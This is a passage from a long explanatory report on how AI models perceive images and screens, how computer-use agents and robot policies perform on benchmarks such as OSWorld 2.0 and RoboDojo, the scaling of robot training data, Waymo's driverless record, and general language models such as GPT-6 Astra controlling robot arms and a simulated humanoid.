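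The difference shows when a generated object has to be exact. In another *OSWorld 2.0* task, agents read the dimensions of a support bracket from an engineering drawing and built a 3D model that looked reasonable but had the wrong geometry. Generated images are also hard to score, so Kelly and colleagues left image generation out of their exam to keep grading objective.

### Simple questions about pictures

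Humanity's First Exam, which Google published in November 2026, measures how reliably models do easy things. Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on social media, sorted them into single skills and wrote new questions. Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a failure had to look absurd. At least one of five models, tested in May or June 2026, also had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries. The final 544 questions, some of which include pictures, form 136 families of four closely related questions.

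The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some drop is unavoidable because errors compound. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time gets four in a row right 89% of the time. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

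Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, though that share depends partly on how many of the questions contain pictures. The more informative result is that letting models reason for longer helped far less with perception than with text and symbols, as one would expect if details were missing from the tokens.

Missing details can't fully explain the errors, though, because the best five models succeeded at least once in every family when given four tries. If the tokens contained no trace of the steam, a model could only get the count right by luck. It seems more likely that the tokens often contain a faint trace of the detail, which the model reads correctly on some tries but not others. If so, better training could fix many of these errors without a new way of encoding pictures.

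*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on 522 visual tasks that people solve by intuition, and sorted 8,573 failed first attempts by cause. If every model tried every task once, those failures make up about two thirds of first attempts. The researchers attributed 53% of the failures to perception, such as misjudging an object's size or which way it faces. Another 41% came from failing to infer something the picture doesn't show directly, such as what happened a moment earlier or how many objects are hidden behind an obstacle. Only 5% were errors of logic, in which the model had the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion.

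*HumanSightBench* (2026) also finds consistent weaknesses. It contains 2,876 short questions in seven categories, ranging from reading text to visual tracking. It excludes ambiguous questions so that errors reflect poor perception rather than a misunderstood task.

Narayanan's objection to Moravec's paradox applies to all these tests. Their makers looked for tasks that people find easy, and Google discarded questions that its five trial models always got right. The results show that models have particular weaknesses, but not how often they misread an ordinary photograph or invoice.

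### Drawings, schematics and scans

A test built from professional work avoids part of this problem. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) describes 200 private tasks that Google DeepMind designed, drawn from ten industries. An agent receives files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics or clinical scans and has to produce finished work, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a marked-up image. It can't complete the task without using the visual files. It has up to 250 turns, in which it can run code, search the web and view images.

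Experts wrote about 70 weighted criteria per task. The headline score excludes the basic checks that any good model should pass. Claude Fable 5.2 led in November with 57%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 53%. Fable cost about $32 per task, five times as much as Carbon. GPT-6.1 Sol scored within ten points of Fable at $1.11 per task.

These percentages are shares of criteria met, so 57% doesn't mean that Fable finished 57% of the tasks to a professional's satisfaction. The scores also depend on several abilities. If a report on a building plan leaves out a fire door, the model may have missed the symbol, or it may not have known that the door mattered. Every task involves reading source files, but the tasks that end in a Word document or a text file had the lowest scores, with no model above 52%. Perception is therefore probably only one of the difficulties.

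### How a model operates a screen

Computer use requires perception and agency at every step. The harness takes a screenshot, and the model responds with an action, such as a click at given coordinates, typed text or a key press. The harness carries out the action, waits for the screen to settle (three seconds on OSWorld 2.0) and takes the next screenshot. Some harnesses let the model send several actions at once. With this option, Claude Opus 4.8 needed 103 screenshots per task instead of about 190 and finished slightly more tasks.

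Inaccurate clicks may have contributed to the short time horizon that METR estimated for computer use in 2025, but they are now less of an obstacle. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra finds the right element 92.7% of the time on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses small targets on the crowded screens of professional software, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even 92.7% accuracy would be far too low if a single missed click made the whole task fail. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 actions per task on OSWorld 2.0. Clicks made up about 27% of actions across the models tested, which would mean about 87 clicks per task. The chance of hitting all 87 would be 0.927⁸⁷, or roughly one in 700. Agents do much better than this because most buttons are easier to hit than those on ScreenSpot-Pro, and because a missed click usually shows up in the next screenshot, so the agent can correct it.

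An agent can also avoid using the screen. It can change a spreadsheet file with a short script instead of finding the right menu, or read a text description of the buttons on a web page instead of looking at them. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and direct connections to other software. Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between these and the visible interface.

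### OSWorld since 2025

The first version of OSWorld has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, such as changing a setting or editing a document. Each takes a person about two minutes. A program checks the computer's final state and marks the agent's attempt as a pass or a fail. In the original evaluation, people completed 72.4% of the tasks.

| Date | System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Best model in the original evaluation | 12.2% |
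| 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |

The first row comes from *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), and the August results come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). In 2025 Epoch AI expected the best score to pass 85% by the end of that year. It didn't do so until about the middle of 2026, but that is still a fast rise from 42.5%.

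Scores from before and after July 2025 are not strictly comparable. gentic.news reports that OSWorld's makers fixed more than 300 bugs in the tasks that month and released the result as OSWorld-Verified, the version used for the three 2026 scores. Some of the improvement may come from these repairs. The human score of 72.4% dates from the original version, and people would presumably do better on the repaired tasks.

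The checks cover only the final state, so an agent could pass without being able to use the interface as a person would. This is less of a problem for Claude Fable 5's score of 86.0%, because Yutori lists the model among those that had neither a text description of the screen nor a separate way to run code. On short, self-contained tasks, models that operate a computer by sight have passed the first threshold for a saturated benchmark and, based on the available human score, the second.

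### Longer work on the same screens

*OSWorld 2.0* replaces those two-minute tasks with 108 that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's rules, collect receipts from an email account, match them with bank records and recover missing personal details from an earlier report. A new email may change the claim while the agent works, and it should ask the user if the evidence is inconsistent.

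In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. If completed tasks earned full credit, the rest averaged about 43% ((54.8 − 20.6) / 79.4), so most failed runs were far from finished. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

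Newer models do better. Steel.dev, which tracks results for AI agents, had these among its leading scores in late November:

| System | Partial credit | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (modified tasks and grading) | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (offline tasks only) | 72.6% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% |

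The ranking of these systems is unreliable because an August release changed some tasks and their grading, and companies used different parts of the benchmark. Still, the share of completed tasks seems to have risen by about half within five months. By the calculation above, Claude Opus 5 earned an average of about 54% of the credit on tasks it failed to complete, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8.

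Agents are also getting faster and cheaper. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task. Simular's agent cost $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task, which is roughly what an employer would pay a person for an hour and a half of work. But it fails to complete more than two thirds of its tasks, and the employer must also find out which ones it completed, so the third threshold is still some way off.

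### Whether perception is what limits agents

This evidence may mean that models learned to see well enough some time ago and lack only reliability. The analysis in *OSWorld 2.0* mostly supports this reading. Agents forgot constraints, guessed when they should have asked, and spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. They seldom failed because they couldn't work the interface. In a purchasing task, one agent kept following the old rules after a new chat message changed them partway through. Another agent correctly read that only about 398 MB of disk space remained but downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk.

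Better vision didn't lead to more finished work either. On the 45 tasks that required visual precision, GPT-5.5 earned 51.2% of the credit and Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9%, but Opus completed 18.2% of the whole benchmark and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. GPT-5.5 also did slightly better on the visual tasks than on the average task. If perception were its main limit, those tasks should have been among its worst.

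The best evidence for the opposite reading, that perception is now the main limit, comes from tasks that people find easy. Among tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. The researchers attribute this to tasks where a person can simply look, such as closing a moving pop-up or checking an edited video. They conclude that METR's relationship between task length and success carries over only partly from software to computer use. The percentages are consistent with a group of just nine tasks, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

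The agent failed to close the pop-up partly because it was too slow. On a hotel booking page, a promotional window drifted across the screen while the agent was deciding what to do. The agent located the close button correctly, but the button had moved by the time it clicked. If a window moves 50 pixels a second and the agent takes five seconds to respond, the click lands 250 pixels away from the button. A faster model or a harness that tracks the button would help, but a sharper picture would not.

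Perception can also improve quickly once laboratories can check it. OpenAI reports that the score on a test of transcribing printed string quartets rose from 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.84 for GPT-6 Astra, where 1 is a perfect copy. A program can compare the transcription with the known notes, and developers can generate practice pages, screens and charts with known answers. Scaling worked in mathematics under the same conditions. They are harder to meet when a model must infer a person's intention or a hidden object, because the picture doesn't determine the answer.

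The first reading fits ordinary office software better. Agents see most of what they need there, and they can often get the rest through files and code. They fail because they forget constraints and check their work too little, which are weaknesses of agency. With drawings, video and other inherently visual material, agents still often misperceive what is there, and neither longer reasoning nor a script reliably fixes this. Robots depend on their cameras in the same way, and they also have to act before the scene changes.

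## Robot models trained on physical data

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Most current policies predict about a second of movement at a time, because waiting for a new image before each small movement would make them too slow for a changing scene.

### From camera images to movements

Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a policy of this kind that the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. It works in a cycle:

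1. Up to four cameras, such as one facing forward and one on each wrist, supply their current pictures and up to six earlier ones taken a second apart. The robot adds the positions of its joints.
2. A text prompt names the task ("peel vegetables") and the next part of it ("pick up the peeler"). A second model can add a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.
3. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters processes all this. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the next 50 steps of movement.
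4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps. Meanwhile the policy starts on the next 50, using newer pictures.

Most of the robots receive 50 commands a second, but the policy computes a new plan only two or three times a second. Each plan takes time to compute, so Ai and colleagues train the model to handle delays of up to 240 milliseconds, long enough for a cup rolling at half a metre a second to travel 12 centimetres.

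The action expert works much like an image generator. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper on a similar policy from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, gives the details. The training procedure takes a recorded sequence of movements *a* and mixes it with random noise ε:

aτ = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ε

The network receives a mixture of real movements (a) and noise (ε), along with the pictures and the instruction, and learns to predict the difference, a − ε. In use, it starts from pure noise and takes five steps, each adding a fifth of the predicted difference.

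This method helps because a robot often has more than one good way to move. Suppose half the people in the training data reached round the left side of a mug and half round the right. A model trained to minimise its average error directly would aim between the two and hit the mug. With this method, the random starting point leads to one route or the other.

### Where the data comes from

The training procedure needs recorded movements, and no collection of these is comparable in size to the text on the internet. A video of someone folding a shirt doesn't include the angle of each joint or the force of each grip. Developers have to collect or generate most of the data themselves, from five main sources.

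The most direct way to collect this data is remote operation, in which a person steers the robot and software records each command. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, point out that this data grows only in proportion to human working time and that one robot can supply at most 24 hours a day. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), an earlier Xiaomi model, the developers recorded 338 hours of taking Lego apart and 400 hours of folding towels. One operator working 40 hours a week would need more than four months to record that much.

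Wearable and handheld devices can collect training data without a robot. People do ordinary jobs while holding grippers like a robot's, and cameras and sensors record what they do. Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of data this way in homes, shops, offices and industrial sites. A vision-language model then labelled the whole collection in about two weeks by describing what changed in each short clip.

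The American company Generalist has collected even more data. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours, with over 10,000 more added each week. Recording 10,000 hours in a week would take 250 people working 40 hours each. By April 2026, the company had over half a million hours.

Ordinary video is even cheaper, but human hands look and move differently from grippers. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) describes an experiment with an older model, π0.5. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a robot policy built on a model that already understands pictures and text.) The researchers estimated the 3D positions of people's hands in video from wearable cameras and treated these as another robot's movements. In one task, the robot data showed how to put eggs into cartons,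 and only the human video showed how to sort them by colour. Across four tasks of this kind, adding the video roughly doubled performance.

Human video helped more when the model had first trained on more varied robot data. On the egg task, adding robot data beyond about 60% of the collection stopped helping the model trained without human video but kept helping the one trained with it. If this holds more widely, each hour of robot data also makes cheap human video more useful.

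Simulation can produce as much practice as a developer has compute for. But simulated objects don't behave quite like real ones, so a policy that works in the simulator may fail on a real robot.

The last source of data is the robot's own practice. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on recordings of earlier models at work, including their failures. People marked the mistakes and rated each recording's quality from 1 to 5. In use, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. In a test on folding T-shirts and shorts, a model trained with these labels kept improving as the researchers added lower-quality recordings, whereas one trained without the labels could get worse.

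### What more data buys

Sartor and Thompson gathered 327 papers to find out how much robot policies improve with scale. They fitted each suitable experiment with a power law, in which D is the amount of data and E is a floor that more data can't remove:

failure rate = (A / D)^α + E

They used the same form for the number of parameters and for training compute. If the floor is zero, halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/α) times as much of the resource:

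| Resource | Median exponent α | Increase needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.217 | 24 times |
| Parameters | 0.172 | 56 times |
| Training compute | 0.105 | 736 times |

The best systems in these experiments succeeded 67% of the time on average, and Sartor and Thompson note that homes and factories often need success rates above 99%. At the median exponent, cutting failures from 33% to 1% would take about ten million times as much data. The mean exponents imply that halving failures takes about 6 times as much data on tasks the policy has trained on, and 88 times as much on unfamiliar ones.

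These figures are rough. Only 13% of the papers tested scaling, many with just two or three data points, and the compute figure comes from a single paper. Most of the models were tiny by later standards.

Companies have since run larger experiments on their own models. In Generalist's tests of GEN-0, a model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped learning from additional data, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The company compares this to a phase transition, though testing so few sizes makes it hard to tell a sudden change from a gradual one. Among the larger models, error in predicting the next movement fell along a power law as pretraining data increased, and performance improved on all 16 sets of tasks. More pretraining also raised success rates on real robots, in comparisons where the evaluators did not know which model they were watching.

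Xiaomi published success rates for a similar experiment with a subset of about 20,000 hours. Its researchers pretrained a 5-billion-parameter model on different amounts of handheld-gripper data, gave each version the same further training on robots, and tested it on four household tasks in rooms it had not seen:

| Pretraining data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
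| 20,000 hours | 75% |

Failures fell from 47% to 25% as the data grew from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, an exponent of about 0.30. That is roughly twice the older average for unfamiliar tasks, and it means that halving failures takes ten times as much data. Even at that rate, reaching 99% success in unseen rooms would take about 40,000 times as much data, or 800 million hours, which would take some 1,500 years to collect at 10,000 hours a week. An extrapolation that far from three points is unreliable, but it suggests that recording more of the same data will not be enough.

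Success also rose with model size, from 61% with about 2 billion parameters to 75% with 5 billion and 79% with 10 billion. Xiaomi's researchers concluded that data was now the main bottleneck. Generalist has announced that robotics is "no longer limited by data", but by this it means that it has found a way to collect data quickly, and its own results show that its models still benefit from more.

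### Reliability on chosen tasks

Generalist's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, reports an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for GEN-0. Each task needed only about an hour of robot data in addition to pretraining.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

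The averages for the two weaker versions, 19% and 64%, exactly match their averages on these three tasks, so the headline comparison is probably based on just these three. Generalist says other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

Scale alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. Generalist had roughly doubled its data since GEN-0, and at Sartor and Thompson's median exponent, doubling the data would cut a 36% failure rate only to about 31%. Generalist also credits better pretraining methods, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model. Similarly, in Go and mathematics, scaling worked once researchers had found a method that made good use of it.

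The company also filmed long runs without human intervention, including runs of 86 T-shirts, over 200 boxes and over 1,800 packs of blocks. Even if the robot folded all 86 shirts perfectly, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5%. The run of 1,800 is much stronger evidence of reliability, since a robot that needed help in 1% of attempts would almost never get that far.

Whether a 99% success rate is enough depends on the job. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so working continuously it would fold nearly 300 an hour and spoil about three. That could be acceptable on a packing line with a worker nearby, but people would soon tire of a home robot that dropped one plate in a hundred. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) attributes the performance figures to the company and repeats the company's caveat that some tasks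 need more than 99%.

π0.7 reaches similar levels on some difficult tasks without separate training for each. According to Ai and colleagues, it often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks that were in its training data. It matched specialist versions of an earlier model, each trained by reinforcement learning for one job, at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry.

### Unfamiliar tasks

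Success rates drop on new tasks. π0.7 typically succeeds 60% to 80% of the time on tasks, or combinations of task and robot, that were not in its training data. Ai and colleagues admit that they can't always tell what counts as new, because such a large dataset may contain a related skill under another label.

The clearest test of π0.7 used a large two-armed robot for which there were no recordings of laundry folding. The model had learned to fold shirts on a smaller robot, and it succeeded 80% of the time on the large one. Ten experienced remote operators, who had also never folded shirts with that robot, succeeded 80.6% of the time. π0.7 matched the experts only in a limited sense, because they were seeing and gripping through a machine and would have done much better with their own hands.

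Such transfer seems to depend on variety in the data. Removing the most varied 20% of the robot data reduced performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random 20%.

π0.7 still needed a coach for longer unfamiliar tasks. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when asked to, but a person could talk it through the job one instruction at a time. The researchers then trained the part of the system that chooses the next step on those spoken instructions, without recording any new movements. After that, the robot could do the job alone about as well as with the coach.

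In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described teaching a robot a task with a single demonstration. The developers put a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds into the model's 30-second memory, and the robot attempted the task with no further training. Over ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time. Ten small training updates on five minutes of data raised the success rate to 83%. These updates changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model had already learned most of what it needed during pretraining.

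A demonstration recorded in a simulator also worked as a prompt on some tasks, although the model had never trained on simulated data. In another test, a model that had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush used a banana when given one instead. These are signs of flexibility, but the tasks take only seconds, and the model loses a skill learned only from a demonstration in memory when that demonstration is removed.

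Since these results come from the companies that built the models, public benchmarks are a useful check. Xiaomi ran its model on several that other researchers had designed. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, it averaged 57.4%, against 46.6% for the best earlier system. The average hides a steep decline:

- 80.2% on single skills from the training data
- 57.1% on familiar tasks that combine several skills
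- 32.1% on new combinations

If a task needed five skills in a row and each worked 80.2% of the time, the robot would finish 33% of attempts. Errors compound for robots as they do for software agents, and combining the skills in a new way probably also makes each step harder.

RoboDojo, which also tests precision, memory and open-ended instructions, is harder still and is not saturated. Xiaomi's model set a record there with a success rate of 13.9%, and its rate on open-ended instructions was 3.6%. Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 averaged 6.9%. Simulated scenes differ from the real recordings most of these models learned from, so the scores may understate what they can do on a real robot.

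### What self-driving shows about reliability

Self-driving cars have a much longer record than household robots. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began as a self-driving project in 2009. Human Progress' *Waymo has doubled its weekly paid robotaxi trips since May*, quoting NBC News, reports that it passed 100,000 paid rides a week only in 2024, fifteen years after it began.

Waymo's ridership has grown fast since then. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that paid rides rose from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 500,000 a week in the spring of 2026. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) counts 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the 2024 total. The company's co-chief executive told Technology Magazine to expect a million a week by the end of 2026 (*Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*). In September, Waymo opened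 in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

Waymo's driverless cars have a better safety record than human drivers. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. It estimates that this amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies about one every 1.5 million miles instead of one every 260,000. The analysis is Waymo's own and covers only places where it chose to operate, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily.

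Driving in those cities has therefore passed the second threshold, expert level, on safety. It has also passed much of the third, because the cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. It is less certain that the service is cheap enough. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses data from the state regulator to show that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger.

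This timetable does not apply directly to other robots, because driving demands unusual reliability. If each mile counts as a task, one injury crash in 1.5 million miles is a failure rate 15,000 times lower than GEN-1's 1%. A spoiled box is much less serious than an injury, so robots could do many factory jobs long before they became as reliable as driverless cars. Newer robots also start with pretrained models that did not exist in 2009.

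Driving is easier than household robotics in other ways. A car only has to steer, accelerate and brake while avoiding collisions, on roads built to common rules. A household robot has to handle objects, many of them soft, slippery or breakable, in rooms that no one has mapped. Erdil expected mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be among the last to lose work to AI, and that still looks reasonable.

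### Data, checks and compute

Robotics now partly meets the first of the three conditions that games, language and mathematics shared. Half a million hours of data is roughly the waking hours of one long human life. But collecting more depends on people's time. At 10,000 hours a week, doubling the dataset takes about a year and doubling it again takes about two more, unless the company keeps hiring people and building devices. By contrast, compute for leading AI models grows more than fourfold every year.

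Robotics only partly meets the second condition, because predicted movements are easy to check but task success is not. A program can compare a predicted movement with the recorded one, just as it compares a predicted word with the next word in a text, and pretraining has produced regular scaling laws in both cases. But a movement can differ from the recording and still work, and a tiny error can make the robot drop a cup. To learn whether a task succeeded, someone usually has to watch the robot or build a detector for that task.

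Practice is also slow for robots. Training a software agent by reinforcement learning might use 64 attempts at one task, all running at once. Cooking a sweet potato takes π0.7 up to five minutes, so 64 attempts could occupy one robot for more than five hours, and someone would have to put the potato back each time. With more robots, a company can run attempts in parallel, but it can't speed up the physical process in each one. Simulation avoids the wait only where the simulator is accurate enough.

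This also limits how much compute robotics can use. Where developers give a size, the policies described here have about 1 to 10 billion parameters, partly because data is limited and partly because the policies must respond in a fraction of a second. A model solving a math problem can benefit from an hour of reasoning before it answers. A robot could also spend an hour planning how to tidy a room, but it would have to decide how to catch a falling glass almost instantly.

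Robotics in 2026 therefore looks more like language around the time of GPT-3 than like mathematics after o1. Generalist makes the same comparison. Pretraining improves many robot skills at once, and a few are becoming good enough to sell. Robotics lacks the second stage, in which models improved at mathematics by practising at enormous scale on problems whose answers were checked automatically.

### Hands, touch and the cost of machines

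Some of the remaining limits come from the robot's hardware. Every robot arm in the π0.7 experiments ended in a gripper with two parallel jaws, which can fold a shirt but can't roll a screw between finger and thumb. The remote operators' score of 80.6% on shirts may partly reflect the limits of this equipment, though they were also new to that robot. A better policy can make fuller use of a gripper but can't remove its physical limits. Generalist says that GEN-1 now works with a broad range of robot hands, so developers may not need to start again when better hands become available.

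The lack of touch data causes a similar problem. π0.7 receives pictures and joint positions but no signals from sensors in the fingertips. A person feels a wet glass begin to slip before seeing it move. If the robot's cameras and joints register nothing until the glass is falling, no amount of training can teach the model to detect the slip sooner, just as a language model can't report a detail missing from its image tokens. Remote operators usually can't feel the grip either, so their recordings don't show how a person would have used touch.

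Finally, a company can copy a software agent onto thousands of chips as soon as the agent works, but it has to build more robots to do more physical work. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates that Waymo has over 1,200 cars in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles. Across those cars, Hubbard's figure of about 357,000 rides a week in California is at most about 24 rides per car per day. Waymo could turn some of its empty miles into paid ones, but beyond that, carrying twice as many passengers takes roughly twice as many cars, however good the driving model becomes.

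## General-purpose agents that control robots

Robots take time to build, but they no longer need a model trained specifically to control them. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes general models such as Claude using a robot as a tool, much as they use a web browser. Because the model runs in the cloud and needs no tuning for a particular robot, one update could improve every connected robot.

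Language models used to have a smaller role in robotics. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces this work to SayCan, a Google system from 2022. Its language model could split "clean up the spill" into steps such as fetching a rag, but other software had to turn each step into movements, which proved harder. As late as July 2026, general models could hardly control a robot's movements themselves. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), models directly steering a simulated arm completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove.

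OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The following week, an OpenAI employee posted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge that Astra had painted with a cheap robot arm, on its fifth attempt.

### How a coding model operates an arm

In the simplest arrangement, the model chooses every movement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, gave models pictures from three cameras and the current positions of two robot arms. The model replied with a target position, angle and opening width for one or both grippers. Ordinary planning software worked out how to bend the joints. The next set of pictures came with a measurement of how far each gripper had ended up from its target, so the model could correct itself.

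A model that can program has another option, which is to write code that controls the robot. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, illustrate this with a robot that has to put a moka pot on a stove:

1. The agent writes a program that finds the pot in the camera image, aims the gripper at the pot's centre and closes it.
2. It runs the program. The pictures show that the fingers have closed on empty air beside the handle.
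3. It rereads its code, changes the target to the handle and tries again from fifty starting positions.
4. The gripper lifts the pot in most of them, so the agent writes a short note about the failure and the fix, which agents working on other tasks can read.

The scene is a composite, but existing systems carry out all of these steps. A coding agent uses the same loop to fix a bug, except that it can run a test suite to check the result. A program can look up the pot's position in a simulator, but with a real robot, something has to judge from the pictures whether the pot is upright and on the burner. Li and colleagues report that the best of thirteen automatic judges scored 0.77 on a measure of accuracy where guessing gives 0.5. An agent that relies on such a judge will sometimes save a note about a fix that didn't work.

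### Slow decisions and fast movements

Berman and colleagues found that language models made one decision every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without step-by-step reasoning. A robot policy such as π0.7 makes a new plan two or three times a second. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, 200 to 400 times as many as the language models made, so the researchers paused the simulation while the model generated each decision.

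A robot arm bolted to a table can wait while the model decides what to do, but the delays add up. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) cites a test in which Astra took an average of 2.5 minutes to place one block. It proposes that agents write reusable routines, so that the model chooses a complete motion, such as picking up a cup, and the code carries out the small steps at full speed.

The agent can also leave the movements to a robot policy and supervise it. In July this usually made things worse, because models stopped the policy when it was right or let it continue when it was wrong. By September, Astra could help by correcting the target of a movement or moving the arm into a good starting position, then letting Physical Intelligence's π0.5 do the rest. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports a 48% success rate for this combination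 on a selection of tasks from RoboDojo, the simulated benchmark on which Xiaomi's policy had set a record of 13.9%.

### Three months on RoboDojo

Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on all 42 RoboDojo tasks without help from a robot policy. Its success rate over 2,100 trials was 22.5%, higher than that of any of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard. The best of those policies, Xiaomi's, reached 19.3%. GPT-5.5 reached 0.9% using the same interface.

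Astra's strengths were almost the reverse of a robot policy's. It succeeded in 60% of trials at arranging the largest possible number, a task on which no policy reached 5%. But it built a tower of blocks in only 2% of trials, while the best policy did so in 79%. In one attempt it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. Across all precision tasks, it succeeded 4% of the time.

Much of this clumsiness came from the harness. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, started with the same harness, which scored 29.7 out of 100 on their selection of trials, counting partial credit. They made two groups of changes:

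- They kept all the pictures from the current attempt instead of the last two sets, and stopped each movement after about 0.8 seconds so that the model could look again. The score rose to 38.0.
- They added readings from the grippers and an estimate of how far away each part of the picture was, let the model calculate positions in code, and removed the limit on its number of decisions. The score rose to 50.3.

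The distance estimates were often wrong by tens of centimetres, but in 42 attempts they reduced the number of times a gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16. Showing the model a demonstration, or letting it build a library of its own skills, did not clearly help. The final version cost at least $12.53 per attempt.

Other systems did better. *LEAP* (2026), which carries out only plans that pass a formal check, reached a 73.8% success rate by November. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 81.9% for Astra under more generous conditions. Before the test, Astra studied recorded demonstrations of each task and wrote notes and code for itself. It could then take up to ten times the official number of steps, which roughly tripled its success rate. With the extra steps, it noticed failed movements, changed its approach and finished about three quarters of the attempts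 that the official limit would have cut off.

Noticing and repairing mistakes is a large part of agency, so this is good evidence that agency helps a robot. Agency helps less outside the simulator, where some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone. The study also tested Astra on eight real robot setups and found that safety rules and mechanical limits left little room for extra attempts. Recorded demonstrations of the right task are also expensive and often don't exist.

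### A simulated humanoid

In October 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published a preview of its tests with physical robot arms. In November it moved on to a simulated humanoid, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes ten tasks based on household and light industrial work. For each task, a model gets five practice episodes in different scenes, then keeps only the notes and code it has written. It starts each of the ten scored episodes with the same copy of those files, in a new room with different lighting and details.

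| Model | Score out of 100 | Episodes completed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

The navigation benchmark is saturated, since every model walked the robot to its goal in every episode without moving a package. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor.

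No model completed the dishwasher task, and only five dishes ended up in the rack across all 90 episodes. None got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 episodes, but 40 of those were in navigation and the three tasks it completed every time. It completed only 21 of 60 episodes on the other six tasks. A shirt changes shape as soon as a hand touches it, unlike a piano key, which stays in place and responds to a simple press.

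### Good understanding, weak hands

RoboColiseum, another simulated benchmark, separates these abilities more clearly. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, ran four general models on it in October through a shared harness and compared them with the leading robot policies. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

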